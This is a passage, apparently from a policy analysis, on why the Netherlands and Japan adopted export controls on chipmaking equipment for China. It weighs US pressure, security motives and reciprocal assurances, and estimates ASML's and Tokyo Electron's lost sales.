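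The list of attendees at the January 17, 2023 meeting is more informative than the remarks. *Pool Reports of January 17, 2023* (Figueroa Hernandez, 2023) lists the US commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the National Security Council's senior director for technology among those present. The Dutch brought their foreign ministry's coordinator for economic resilience and security. Heads of government were now dealing with controls on chipmaking tools, so a Dutch refusal would have meant turning down the US president.

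Rutte had said a few days earlier that he did not feel under pressure at all. Schreinemacher said more bluntly that American officials could not press the Netherlands for two years and then expect it to "sign on the dotted line", and that it would not. Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reports that she also called the American worries justified. Her two statements are compatible, since a minister can share a concern and still resent being told what to do about it.

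### How the foreign direct product rule works as a threat

ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron builds most of its machines in Japan, but both use American parts and software. If Washington applies the foreign direct product rule to these machines, the companies need US permission to ship them to China, even when their own government requires no licence. A company that ships without permission risks American penalties and the loss of its American parts. A government that refuses Washington's request for export controls therefore protects its companies' sales only as long as Washington does not apply the rule.

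The foreign direct product rule differs from the 25% threshold, though Van Gerven's account treats them as the same thing. The threshold depends on how much of a machine's value is American, while the rule depends on how the machine or its components were made, so it can cover a machine with hardly any American parts. The failed audit of 2019 therefore did not rule out using it.

According to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*, the Biden administration applied the rule to certain foreign-made chips in October 2022 but left out the machines that make them, and pressed its allies to restrict those. Washington could therefore still extend the rule to the machines during the talks. CEPA, writing after Rutte's White House visit in January 2023, reported that the United States had threatened holdouts with a ban on selling China equipment containing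 "even the smallest amount" of American technology. Van Gerven, relying on Politico, also thought the rule left the Dutch with little choice. Neither names an official who made the threat.

The effect on the acceptance condition can be written down. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that Washington will impose its own rule after a refusal, and that its companies would then lose sales worth S. Then

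**P = q × S + any other penalties**

The hypothetical country from the first section faced €4 billion in costs and valued the security benefit and the assurances together at €2 billion, so it accepts only if P is more than €2 billion. If the only penalty is an American rule that would cost its companies €3 billion in sales, it accepts once it estimates the chance of American action at more than two in three. If a broader rule would cost them €4 billion, a chance above one in two is enough.

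The risk of Chinese retaliation is a reason for the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse to adopt the controls themselves, because Beijing has less reason to punish them for a restriction that Washington imposes. A government certain of losing the sales either way might prefer to have Washington overrule it publicly and take the blame. A government that adopts the restriction itself accepts that blame, but it can decide which machines need a licence, who receives one and when the rules start. The Dutch overlay limit and the licences that ran to the end of 2023 show the value of that control. The online magazine Domino Theory interprets the later Dutch controls as an attempt to keep as much autonomy as possible under American pressure.

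There were also reasons to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. American officials wanted Dutch and Japanese help with enforcement and with later rounds of controls, and toolmakers that kept losing sales because their machines contained American parts would have a reason to look for other suppliers. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not simply buy the same equipment from allies, and "that's why we have to work with them". The administration probably would not have negotiated for three months if it had thought it could get everything by decree.

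But in October 2023, about seven weeks after the Dutch list took effect, Washington restricted sales of the older immersion machines that the list had left out. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* explains that the threshold for American content fell from 25% to zero for ASML. Domino Theory attributes the restriction to the foreign direct product rule, but IO+'s explanation is correct. The legal route hardly mattered to a Dutch minister, because either way Washington had shown that it would control ASML's exports without Dutch consent and that accepting one request would not prevent another.

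American officials could also go directly to ASML. *U.S. pressured Netherlands to block China-bound chip machinery* (Koc and Jacobs, 2024) cites unnamed people who said that US officials asked the company in late 2023 to immediately halt some scheduled shipments to China. ASML still held Dutch licences for those shipments. The same people said it cancelled some of the shipments.

### The threat of July 2024 and the exemption that followed

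The best-known use of the threat came eighteen months after the original understanding. On 17 July 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. According to the report, the officials had told the Dutch and Japanese governments that this was increasingly likely unless they tightened their own controls.

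ASML's shares fell by about 10% that day and Tokyo Electron's by about 7%. The report was probably the main cause, but other news may have contributed. ASML published its quarterly results the same morning, and remarks by Donald Trump about Taiwan were unsettling chip shares generally. Both companies' shares rose two weeks later, when Reuters reported that Washington planned to exempt Japan and the Netherlands from the coming rule, so investors evidently thought a good deal of money was at stake.

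On 6 September, between the threat and the final rule, the Dutch government announced that it would require its own licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. According to the Government of the Netherlands, trade minister Reinette Klever said she had decided this "for reasons of security", because technological advances had made exporting the machines riskier. The timing suggests that the US threat influenced the decision. But ASML already needed American licences to send these machines to some Chinese factories, so the new requirement partly moved an existing decision from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government therefore conceded little and may have welcomed the change.

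The American rule, released on 2 December 2024, can cover a foreign tool that contains a single American-origin chip, and CSIS reads it as counting effectively every chip. Japan and the Netherlands were among the countries exempted, but South Korea was not. The exemption belongs under P in the acceptance condition because its value is in avoiding a penalty.

The exemption did not end the threat, because the bureau that wrote the list of exempt countries can change it. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the senior US official for export controls, threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not comply, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025). The MATCH Act of 2026 would turn such warnings into a statutory deadline.

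### Dependence on the alliance

Both countries rely on the United States for their defence. A 1960 treaty commits the United States to act against an armed attack on territory that Japan administers, and American forces use bases in Japan. The Netherlands, a founding member of NATO, has the same kind of commitment from all its allies under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, and the United States is by far the strongest of them. Both treaties also commit their parties to "seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies", but neither makes military protection conditional on export controls.

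Little documented evidence links defence to the chip decision. Biden and Rutte discussed Ukraine and chip controls on the same day, and Rutte said that the Netherlands intended to join an American and German project to supply Ukraine with Patriot air defences. Biden's national security adviser led the final talks in late January, which covered emerging technology and aid to Ukraine, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). This shows that the same people discussed both subjects, but not that one was exchanged for the other.

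IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, from a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, goes further and asserts that the United States made its support for Ukraine part of the negotiations. Losing that support would be a very large penalty, but the public Dutch letters and the White House transcript contain no evidence of this. Allen and Benson make the milder and more believable inference that the American response to Russia's invasion increased Dutch and wider European confidence in the United States, while Europeans were also becoming warier of China. Rutte wrote in February 2023 that the 21st century would be "the century of America".

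This kind of dependence is hard to test because it influences governments without anyone mentioning it. A Japanese prime minister already knows that the US would help defend Japan. In Japan's case, pressure is also hard to separate from the government's own security reasons. Japan most needs American help against China, so the Chinese threat raises both P and V: it makes Washington harder to refuse and gives Japan its own reason to worry about Chinese weapons. The Netherlands is far from China, and its need for American protection in 2023 had more to do with Russia.

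### The reasons the two governments gave

The Dutch cabinet adopted a framework for controlling chip technology on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the American rules. Schreinemacher described it in her letter of 1 December 2022, printed by the Tweede Kamer. She explained that the ordinary test for dual-use exports did not suit a technology found in everything from refrigerators to weapons, in which Dutch companies held a unique position. Officials would therefore weigh each licence against three goals:

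- keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction;
- avoiding undesirable strategic dependence;
- preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Only the first is a conventional reason for export control. The second presumably concerns a future in which Europe has to buy essential chips or machines from China. A Dutch official could cite the third, technological leadership, for or against the same licence. Selling China the best machines might help Chinese companies catch up, but the sales also pay for ASML's research, and losing them could weaken the lead the government wanted to protect.

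The explanatory note to the 2023 regulation, published in the Staatscourant, relies mainly on the first goal. It argues that the listed machines make chips that can contribute crucially to advanced military applications, and that officials must be able to check the end user before export. It adds, without elaborating, that uncontrolled exports could have other significant consequences for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies.

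Wennink disputed the security case. He argued that chips good enough for military use were already available in China and said "that train has left the station". His argument holds for many existing weapons, which do not need the newest chips, but it is weaker against a policy aimed at future systems, including military AI. He also headed the company that would lose the sales.

Japan gave narrower reasons than the Netherlands. On 14 February 2023, more than two weeks after the reported deal, Nishimura said that Japan had made no decision, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). When he presented the 23 items on 31 March, he argued that military use of advanced chips could endanger international peace and security, that the security environment was getting worse, and that the Wassenaar list needed supplementing. He added that Japan led in these machines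 and had responsibilities to the world as an owner of the technology. The METI transcript contains nothing like the Dutch goals of avoiding dependence and keeping a technological lead.

Nishimura also said that Japan had taken account of recent export controls in "relevant countries". After China protested, he repeated on 4 April that Japan was not following the United States, according to METI's record.

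### Coerced or convinced

The Dutch and Japanese denials don't settle whether either government acted under US pressure, because a government that gave in to Washington would have good reason to deny it to its own voters and to Beijing. But if the governments acted under pressure, we would expect different actions and timing than if they acted for their own security reasons.

| | Expected if coerced | Expected if convinced |
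|---|---|---|
| Timing | They act after American pressure, and no sooner than they must | They act when their own view of the risk changes |
| Scope | They restrict the least that will satisfy Washington | They restrict what they think dangerous, asked or not |
| Wording | They borrow American reasons or give vague ones | They give reasons of their own, some of them older than the request |

The timing of the controls supports the coercion explanation, more clearly for the Netherlands than for Japan. Immersion machines had been on the market since the mid-2000s and the Dutch framework was two years old, yet the Dutch government controlled none of the machines until after the American rules and the January talks. It then showed little urgency. Schreinemacher told parliament on 8 March, in a letter printed by the Tweede Kamer, that security required controlling the technology as soon as possible,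 but her government licensed deliveries to China until the end of the year. The December 2020 framework suggests earlier concern, but it also followed the EUV campaign, so American officials may have prompted it too.

The Dutch and Japanese control lists differed in scope. The Dutch list stopped at the NXT:2000i and left a useful machine on sale, so the government seems to have conceded as little as it could. According to CISTEC, Japan listed ten types of deposition machine that had no counterpart on the American list at the time, which seems more than a reluctant government would offer. But American rules also controlled unlisted tools based on what the Chinese factory made, and Japan had no such power. If Japan had promised to prevent backfilling, it could only keep that promise with a long list. The list's length is therefore only modest evidence that Japan was convinced.

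The wording of official statements gives some support to both explanations, US pressure and the governments' own security reasons. The Dutch goals of avoiding dependence and keeping a technological lead were in place before October 2022, so the Dutch did not need to get them from Washington. Yet Schreinemacher's March letter also acknowledged that talks with international partners had shown some of the new controls to be necessary. In Japan, CISTEC understood the new rules as a first step towards a June 2021 proposal by a government advisory panel for controls among a few countries that own a technology and share policy goals. In its comments to METI, CISTEC welcomed the rules on those grounds but was somewhat puzzled that the ministry had presented them as something Japan considered necessary for itself.

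The panel's proposal suggests a third explanation, which fits Japan better than the other two. A government may believe that a sale is dangerous and still allow it, because a foreign competitor would make the sale instead. Emily Benson told The New York Times that both the Dutch and the Japanese worried that this would happen if they left the Chinese market. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching. Once Washington had barred those companies from China's advanced factories, Japan could restrict Tokyo Electron without sending its customers to them. This is enough to explain why Japan acted after October 2022 and not before, even if Washington made no threat.

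The explanation works less well for ASML, which has no American competitor in lithography. Its only rival in immersion machines is Nikon, so the Dutch needed Japan to act at the same time, and a joint agreement gave them that. But ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so the Dutch had little to fear from competitors there, and they still approved a sale in 2018. Pressure, possibly including the contents of the intelligence report, best explains why they later reversed that decision.

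For the Netherlands, the evidence suggests that V was real but moderate, and not enough to produce controls by itself. American pressure seems to have determined when the government acted, and probably how far it went. Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor, came close to admitting both the pressure and the government's own reasons in January 2025, when he said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the two countries "are aligned" on China policy (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). For Japan, V was probably higher, and the need for others to move first probably mattered more. That judgement is less secure, because journalists found out far more about the pressure on The Hague than on Tokyo.

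## What was promised or given in return

Washington also gave the Netherlands and Japan some reasons to agree besides threats and security arguments. These are the assurances (A) in the acceptance condition. They are harder to identify than the pressure, because almost anything good that happened to a Dutch or Japanese chip company around 2023 can be made to look like a reward for agreeing. An assurance helped win a government's agreement only if someone offered it with the controls in mind and the government would not have received it anyway.

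### American companies went first

The United States gave its earliest assurance in October 2022, when it imposed export rules alone, partly to show its allies that it would bear costs too. This assurance was public, came before the talks and was plainly tied to the controls.

The United States gave up less than it seemed to at the time. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, estimates that US controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%, but finds no statistically significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate).

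American toolmakers may lose business later. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes Chinese factories designing American tools out of their production lines because they no longer trust American companies to supply them. But in January 2023 nobody had these figures, and a Dutch or Japanese official could see only that Washington had barred its own companies from part of a large market.

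### The bar on backfilling

According to CSIS's sources, the Netherlands and Japan also promised as part of the understanding not to let their companies replace American equipment in China, so the immediate beneficiaries were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Nobody has reported a matching American promise. Washington had little need to make one, because it had already stopped its companies from supplying China's advanced factories, and no American company makes lithography machines that could replace ASML's or Nikon's.

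The arrangement also protected the two allies from each other, since ASML and Nikon compete in immersion machines.

A bar like this can change a government's decision without anyone paying it. Suppose a country would lose €1 billion in sales by restricting a tool, and would value keeping that tool out of China entirely at €1.2 billion. If foreign rivals fill 80% of the cancelled orders, China loses only a fifth of the machines. If the security benefit shrinks in proportion, it is worth

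€1.2 billion × 0.2 = €0.24 billion,

and the country refuses. If the rivals stop selling too, the country gets the full €1.2 billion for the same €1 billion loss, and it accepts.

Most of the bar's value therefore belongs under V, because it makes the restriction work. The rest belongs under A, because the bar also protects companies against a stronger competitor. CSIS warned that if Dutch and Japanese companies had the Chinese market to themselves, they might go on to displace American companies around the world. Tokyo Electron faced the same danger if its American competitors had that market to themselves.

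It is less clear how well the bar worked. Bonnet and colleagues compared monthly exports to China of products under US controls with exports of other products and to other destinations, from January 2017 to August 2024. They found that the US controls raised the European Union's exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 139% and Japan's by 65%. They interpret this as a sign that US policy had limited reach over foreign companies.

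These increases don't show that anyone broke the understanding. The customs categories combine barred and permitted machines, and Chinese factories were stockpiling both. American toolmakers' sales in China were also growing, so many of the extra Dutch and Japanese machines were probably bought in addition to American ones, not in place of them. Still, the estimated increase across all the supplier countries studied was 28% after the October 2022 controls and 74% after those of November 2023, when both allied lists were already in force. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the lists closed the gap. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the remaining gaps as substantial.

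### Secrecy about the terms

CSIS judges that the White House would have liked a public signing ceremony to show that acting first had worked. It held none, which CSIS attributes to the administration taking its allies' concerns seriously, including their wish for secrecy. If CSIS is right, the United States gave up some political credit to reduce the risk of retaliation from Beijing against the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS reports that the allies wanted secrecy, but the link it draws to retaliation is an inference.

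Secrecy lowers R, the expected retaliation, but it cannot have lowered it much, because Bloomberg reported the deal on the day the talks ended and both governments had to publish their lists within months. They could still keep private who had asked for what, and how strictly officials would treat licence applications from China. A government that wants to tell Beijing it made its own decision has good reason to hide both.

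The Dutch government has continued to withhold details of its exchanges with other governments. In June 2026, the trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands was discussing the MATCH Act with other countries, but that diplomatic confidentiality prevented him from describing the talks (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). A month later, he declined to say whether the US government had shared any evidence for a claim that an ASML machine had reached China in breach of the controls (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

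This secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude about the other assurances, because an unpublished promise could have mattered more than any public one.

### The listing of SMEE

On 15 December 2022, six weeks before the understanding, the US Commerce Department added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) to its Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign customers. Reuters described SMEE as China's only lithography company (*Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, Lincoln Daily News). The listing meant that suppliers needed a licence to send SMEE anything under US jurisdiction, and officials would refuse applications by default.

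CSIS judged that SMEE's listing was "likely a helpful step" for securing Dutch and Japanese agreement. It does not explain why, but the commercial logic is fairly clear. If ASML and Nikon stop selling a machine to China, their customers there will look for a local supplier. SMEE was the obvious candidate, although its most advanced machines, of the dry argon fluoride type, were still prototypes, and CSIS put it more than fifteen years behind its Dutch and Japanese competitors. The listing made it harder for SMEE to catch up by restricting its access to foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers.

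Officially, however, the United States listed SMEE because it had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation (Federal Register, 2022). Washington also had an obvious motive independent of its allies, since restricting foreign lithography machines achieves little if China can build its own. It would probably have listed SMEE anyway, and nobody has reported that the Netherlands or Japan asked it to.

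The protection was also incomplete, because the listing applied only to goods under US jurisdiction. CSIS noted that Germany, a leading maker of components for chipmaking tools, still had to be brought into the agreement. The listing had some value to ASML and Nikon, but the only evidence that it was part of a bargain is one cautious sentence from well-connected analysts.

### Japan's chip programme and its minerals

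Rapidus is a Japanese chipmaker backed by eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, and a great deal of public money. It planned to mass-produce 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027, although Japan had no factory making logic chips anywhere near that advanced. IBM agreed to help develop the technology in December 2022, during the export control talks. The order of events around the agreement suggests that it was not a reward for Japan's cooperation, despite the timing.

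| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Japan's trade ministry publishes a strategy for rebuilding the chip industry |
| May 2022 | The US and Japan agree on principles for cooperating on chips |
| June 2022 | Japan approves up to ¥476 billion for a factory led by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC |
| August 2022 | Rapidus is founded |
| **October 2022** | **The US imposes its controls** |
| November 2022 | Japan announces ¥70 billion for Rapidus |
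| December 2022 | IBM and Rapidus announce their partnership |
| **January 2023** | **The three governments reach their understanding** |
| **March 2023** | **Japan presents its list of 23 items** |
| April 2023 | Japan announces another ¥260 billion for Rapidus |

Japan had a subsidy policy, a large foreign factory and an understanding with Washington on chip cooperation before the American controls existed. It wanted to rebuild an industry it had once led and to depend less on Taiwan. The United States also wanted advanced chips from somewhere other than Taiwan, so it had its own reason to welcome the partnership.

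IBM's help is harder to dismiss as something given in return, because Japan could not have produced the technology with subsidies alone. The Japanese government was counting on American help for Rapidus, which gave it one more reason not to quarrel with Washington in January 2023. But there is no public evidence that American officials made the help conditional on Japan accepting export controls.

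Japan funded the subsidies itself, and most of the money went to chipmakers. Some of it reaches toolmakers, including foreign ones, when the new factories buy equipment. Rapidus, for example, installed an EUV machine from ASML in December 2024. CSIS thought governments might one day coordinate their subsidies to avoid building duplicate factories, and that aligned export controls were more or less a precondition for this. It presented this as a hope for later policy and did not list it among the terms of the understanding.

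American help with critical minerals looks more like a real offer, but it came with a later request. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China had threatened economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that American officials were working with Japan on a strategy to secure its supplies of critical minerals. This is the best example of an assurance aimed directly at R, since it would have reduced the harm China could do to Japan for agreeing. But it cannot explain Japan's decision a year and a half earlier, and the report described work on a plan, not minerals delivered.

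The United States and Japan also signed an agreement on battery minerals on 28 March 2023, three days before Nishimura presented his list. The agreement helped minerals processed in Japan qualify for American electric-car tax credits, which Congress had restricted the previous August. The timing is probably a coincidence, since both governments had enough reason to sign the agreement without any discussion of chips.

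### Beethoven

In March 2024 the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion in spending for the region around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. The package, Project Beethoven, was meant to pay for housing, transport, technical education and a stronger electricity grid. ASML had complained that the region could not keep up with the company's growth. It had also objected to plans to admit fewer foreign students and reduce a tax break for skilled migrants, and the Dutch press reported that it was considering expanding abroad. The government said it expected ASML to keep its headquarters in the Netherlands.

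All of this would have made sense even if ASML had kept all its Chinese customers, because the Dutch government was trying to keep a growing company from expanding elsewhere. The announcement also came more than a year after the understanding in Washington.

Even if a Dutch minister privately saw Beethoven as compensation for ASML, the money would not count under A. A government that compensates its own company moves the loss from shareholders to taxpayers, and the country as a whole is no better off. The same applies to Japan's subsidies. Such spending could make a restriction more acceptable at home, but only a benefit from abroad reduces the country's net loss.

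### Pax Silica

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip supply, on 23 June 2026, when trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed in Washington. Japan was already a member. The United States had launched the pact in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce dependence on China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch attended the launch but held off signing.

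The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and almost entirely general. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage" and "believe in" various kinds of cooperation. The nearest thing to a benefit is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration also says it is important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which is as close as it comes to an obligation and leaves each country with its own policy. It provides no funding, compensation or exemption from export controls.

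In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Dutch government still predicted more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position, but it did not mention relief from export controls.

Other countries were signing a second declaration that week, on AI opportunity. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the text commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI. The original declaration has no such pledge, although it welcomes rising demand for AI hardware.

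If there was an exchange, the Netherlands gave first. In *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, Sterling and Alper called Dutch membership an important win for American technology diplomacy. Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, and Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

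The date of the signing had another cause. The Dutch had signalled early that they would join but were waiting for the EU, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June.

Membership brought no visible relief over the next five months. On 18 November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that American lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 5 December, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that Prime Minister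 Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. Dutch goodwill may have helped to slow the bill, but Jetten's plan to ask for an exemption indicates that the Netherlands had not obtained one.

### Direct compensation

Nobody has documented any direct compensation for lost sales. There is no public sign that the United States gave ASML, Nikon or Tokyo Electron a grant, tax credit or guaranteed order in return for the 2023 rules. CSIS, whose sources knew some of the confidential terms, mentions none. The United States had no known scheme to compensate its own toolmakers either. The allies avoided a penalty because they were exempt from the American rule of December 2024, but the exemption came with no payment.

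The governments published so little that a hidden payment is possible. But a sum large enough to matter to ASML would probably have shown up in a national budget or a listed company's accounts.

The Dutch also had little reason to demand money at the time, since ASML expected no material effect on its outlook. Both governments therefore accepted a restriction without compensation when their main companies expected to lose little. Neither the United States nor anyone else paid an ally to accept a large loss in this case.

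## What the controls cost the toolmakers

In 2024, the first full year of the Dutch licence requirement, ASML's sales to China rose by 41%. The requirement may still have reduced ASML's sales, because its customers might have bought even more without it. This makes L, the lost sales in the acceptance condition, hard to estimate from a company's accounts.

### Sales to China since 2023

ASML (2025) reports its sales by region in its annual accounts. The table also gives China's share of machine sales alone, excluding servicing and upgrades. All figures for China exclude Taiwan.

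| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share of all sales | China's share of machine sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% | 29% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% | 41% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | €9.5 billion | 29% | 33% |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | about €8.9 billion | about 20% | – |

The shares of machine sales come from press reports. TrendForce, a market research firm, took the 2025 figure from ASML's earnings presentation, and the 2024 figure comes from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. Caixin Global (2026) describes the 29% for 2023 as a share of total revenue, but ASML's accounts put that share at 26%, so 29% is almost certainly the share of machine sales. The 2026 row combines ASML's October forecast for the year, as reported in 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), with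 the share of around 20% that, according to Quell, ASML expects from China.

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. Some reports give 27%, but that is a quarterly figure. The Edge Singapore reports that China's share of machine sales was 27% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. China's share of ASML's total sales for the year, including servicing, was 29%. Together, the two annual shares imply that servicing and upgrades in China were worth roughly €1.4 billion.

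Chinese customers bought about two-thirds of the non-EUV machines ASML sold in 2024, measured by value, up from about half in 2023. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so China's 41% share of its 2024 machine sales, about €8.9 billion, came entirely from other machines. ASML's worldwide sales of those machines were €13.4 billion.

The Japanese figures are patchier. Tokyo Electron sold more than ¥527 billion of equipment in China in the year to March 2023, according to Statista's *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region* (2023), and China was already its largest market. China's share of the company's total sales reached 50% in the second quarter of 2024 (齐, *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, 2026), then fell to 34% in the first quarter of 2025 (AllMind AI, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*) and 27% in the first quarter of 2026 (齐, 2026). Tokyo Electron's total sales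 hardly changed while China's share was falling. Envalith puts them at ¥2,443.5 billion in the year to March 2026, up 0.5%.

Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and Disco together sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion) of equipment in China in the year to March 2026. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), which summarises Nikkei's reporting, gives the fall in these sales as both 10% and 12%, and calls it the first ever. The combined Chinese sales of the three companies that make tools for building circuits on the wafer (Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai) fell by nearly 20%. Advantest and Disco, which make testing and packaging equipment, sold more there than the year before. Separate figures for Screen, which makes cleaning machines, are not available.

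Nikon's possible loss in China is small compared with ASML's. Its whole precision equipment business, which includes its lithography machines, had revenue of ¥167.3 billion (about $1.1 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to Nikon's *Financial Results by Segment*.

### Why sales rose after the governments agreed

Deliveries that the Dutch government licensed until the end of 2023 explain part of that year's sales, but not the much larger sales of 2024. In a 2024 study of toolmakers' finances, CSIS says Chinese factories most likely bought early because they expected more controls. The sellers thought so too. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. In August, a Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling. CSIS concludes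 that many machines in China had probably not been installed yet.

Stockpiling usually ends in a slump, but ASML showed little sign of one by 2025. Dassen, in *Financial performance*, reported that the company's Chinese business in DUV machines was stronger than expected that year, while demand for machines to make mainstream chips stayed weak elsewhere. CSIS's explanation is that Chinese chipmakers concentrated on making older chips once the controls put the most advanced ones out of reach, while many foreign chipmakers held back from investing in older chips because they feared Chinese overcapacity. As a result, China placed a large part of the world's orders for the equipment.

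The carve-outs left suitable machines on sale, and ASML's accounts imply that China spent at least €5.1 billion on immersion machines in 2024, more than half of ASML's immersion sales worldwide. China spent about €8.9 billion on ASML machines that year, and all the dry lithography, measurement and inspection machines that ASML sold worldwide came to only €3.8 billion. At the average price of €75 million, €5.1 billion would buy nearly 70 immersion machines. ASML did not expect licences for its newer models that year, so most of these were presumably the older models that the 2023 rule had left out.

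ASML's sales in Taiwan fell from €8.1 billion in 2023 to €4.4 billion in 2024, which left it with machines to deliver to Chinese factories that had been waiting for them. Caixin Global attributes the surge in its sales to China to this backlog of orders.

### What ASML expected

A government deciding whether to accept a restriction can judge the loss only from forecasts. Throughout 2023, ASML forecast that the Dutch rule would have no material effect on its outlook.

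Dassen gave the reasoning in July 2024, on a call with analysts that CSIS quotes. ASML forecasts its medium- and long-term sales from global demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. "We don't have a specific China element in our models," he said. On this view, if a Chinese factory cannot buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan or the United States will eventually buy it to make the same chips.

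CSIS agrees, concluding that the controls probably changed where companies sold advanced tools but not total demand. This argument is persuasive for advanced tools over the long run, but weaker for a single year, because factories elsewhere may not need the machines until later. It also assumes that customers for the chips China would have made can buy them from someone else, which Chinese companies cut off from foreign chips may be unable to do.

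In November 2024, more than a year after the Dutch rule took effect, ASML told investors that its 2030 revenue could be between €44 billion and €60 billion. It now expects to reach the low end of that range in 2026.

### Three meanings of a lost sale

"Lost sales" can refer to three different amounts:

- the fall in sales to China from one year to the next;
- the gap between actual sales and what the company would have sold without the controls;
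- the sales it will lose in later years if the controls help Chinese competitors to grow.

ASML's sales to China fell by €0.7 billion, or 7%, in 2025. In October of that year, ASML (2025) warned that they would decline significantly in 2026, and the headline of heise's *Lithography systems* predicted a collapse. The latest forecast puts China's share of ASML's 2026 sales at "around 20%", which implies a fall of about €0.6 billion, again about 7%. Because that share is approximate, the fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12%. China's share is dropping much faster than its purchases because ASML expects to sell about 54% more to the rest of the world.

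These falls are a poor measure of what the controls cost, because fear of further controls had helped make the previous two years exceptionally strong. In their remarks on regional sales, Tokyo Electron's managers said China's share dropped in early 2025 because some shipments had gone out a quarter early and investment by newer customers had peaked. They did not mention export controls in those remarks. Nikkei's reporting on the Japanese companies puts more weight on Chinese competition.

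### An estimate of the sales lost in 2024

L should be the gap between actual sales and what sales would have been without controls. Nobody can observe that gap, but a rough estimate for ASML's immersion machines in 2024 gives an idea of its size.

Some Chinese factories that bought an older immersion machine would have preferred a newer one. ASML still made a sale to them and lost only the difference in price. Other factories, mainly the advanced ones that American rules also barred from buying the older models, bought nothing. ASML lost the full price of those machines unless it sold them to another customer. So

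**loss = (cancelled orders × share not sold elsewhere × full price) + (downgraded orders × price difference)**

The estimate uses a full price of €85 million, the middle of the reported range for the newest immersion machines. The €25 million price difference and the numbers of orders are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Cancelled machines sold elsewhere | Half | A quarter | None |
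| Downgraded orders | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| **Estimated loss** | **€0.34 billion** | **€0.89 billion** | **€2.75 billion** |
| Share of ASML's 2024 sales | 1.2% | 3.1% | 9.7% |

In the middle case, for example, the loss is about €640 million on cancelled orders (10 × 0.75 × €85 million) and €250 million on downgraded orders (10 × €25 million).

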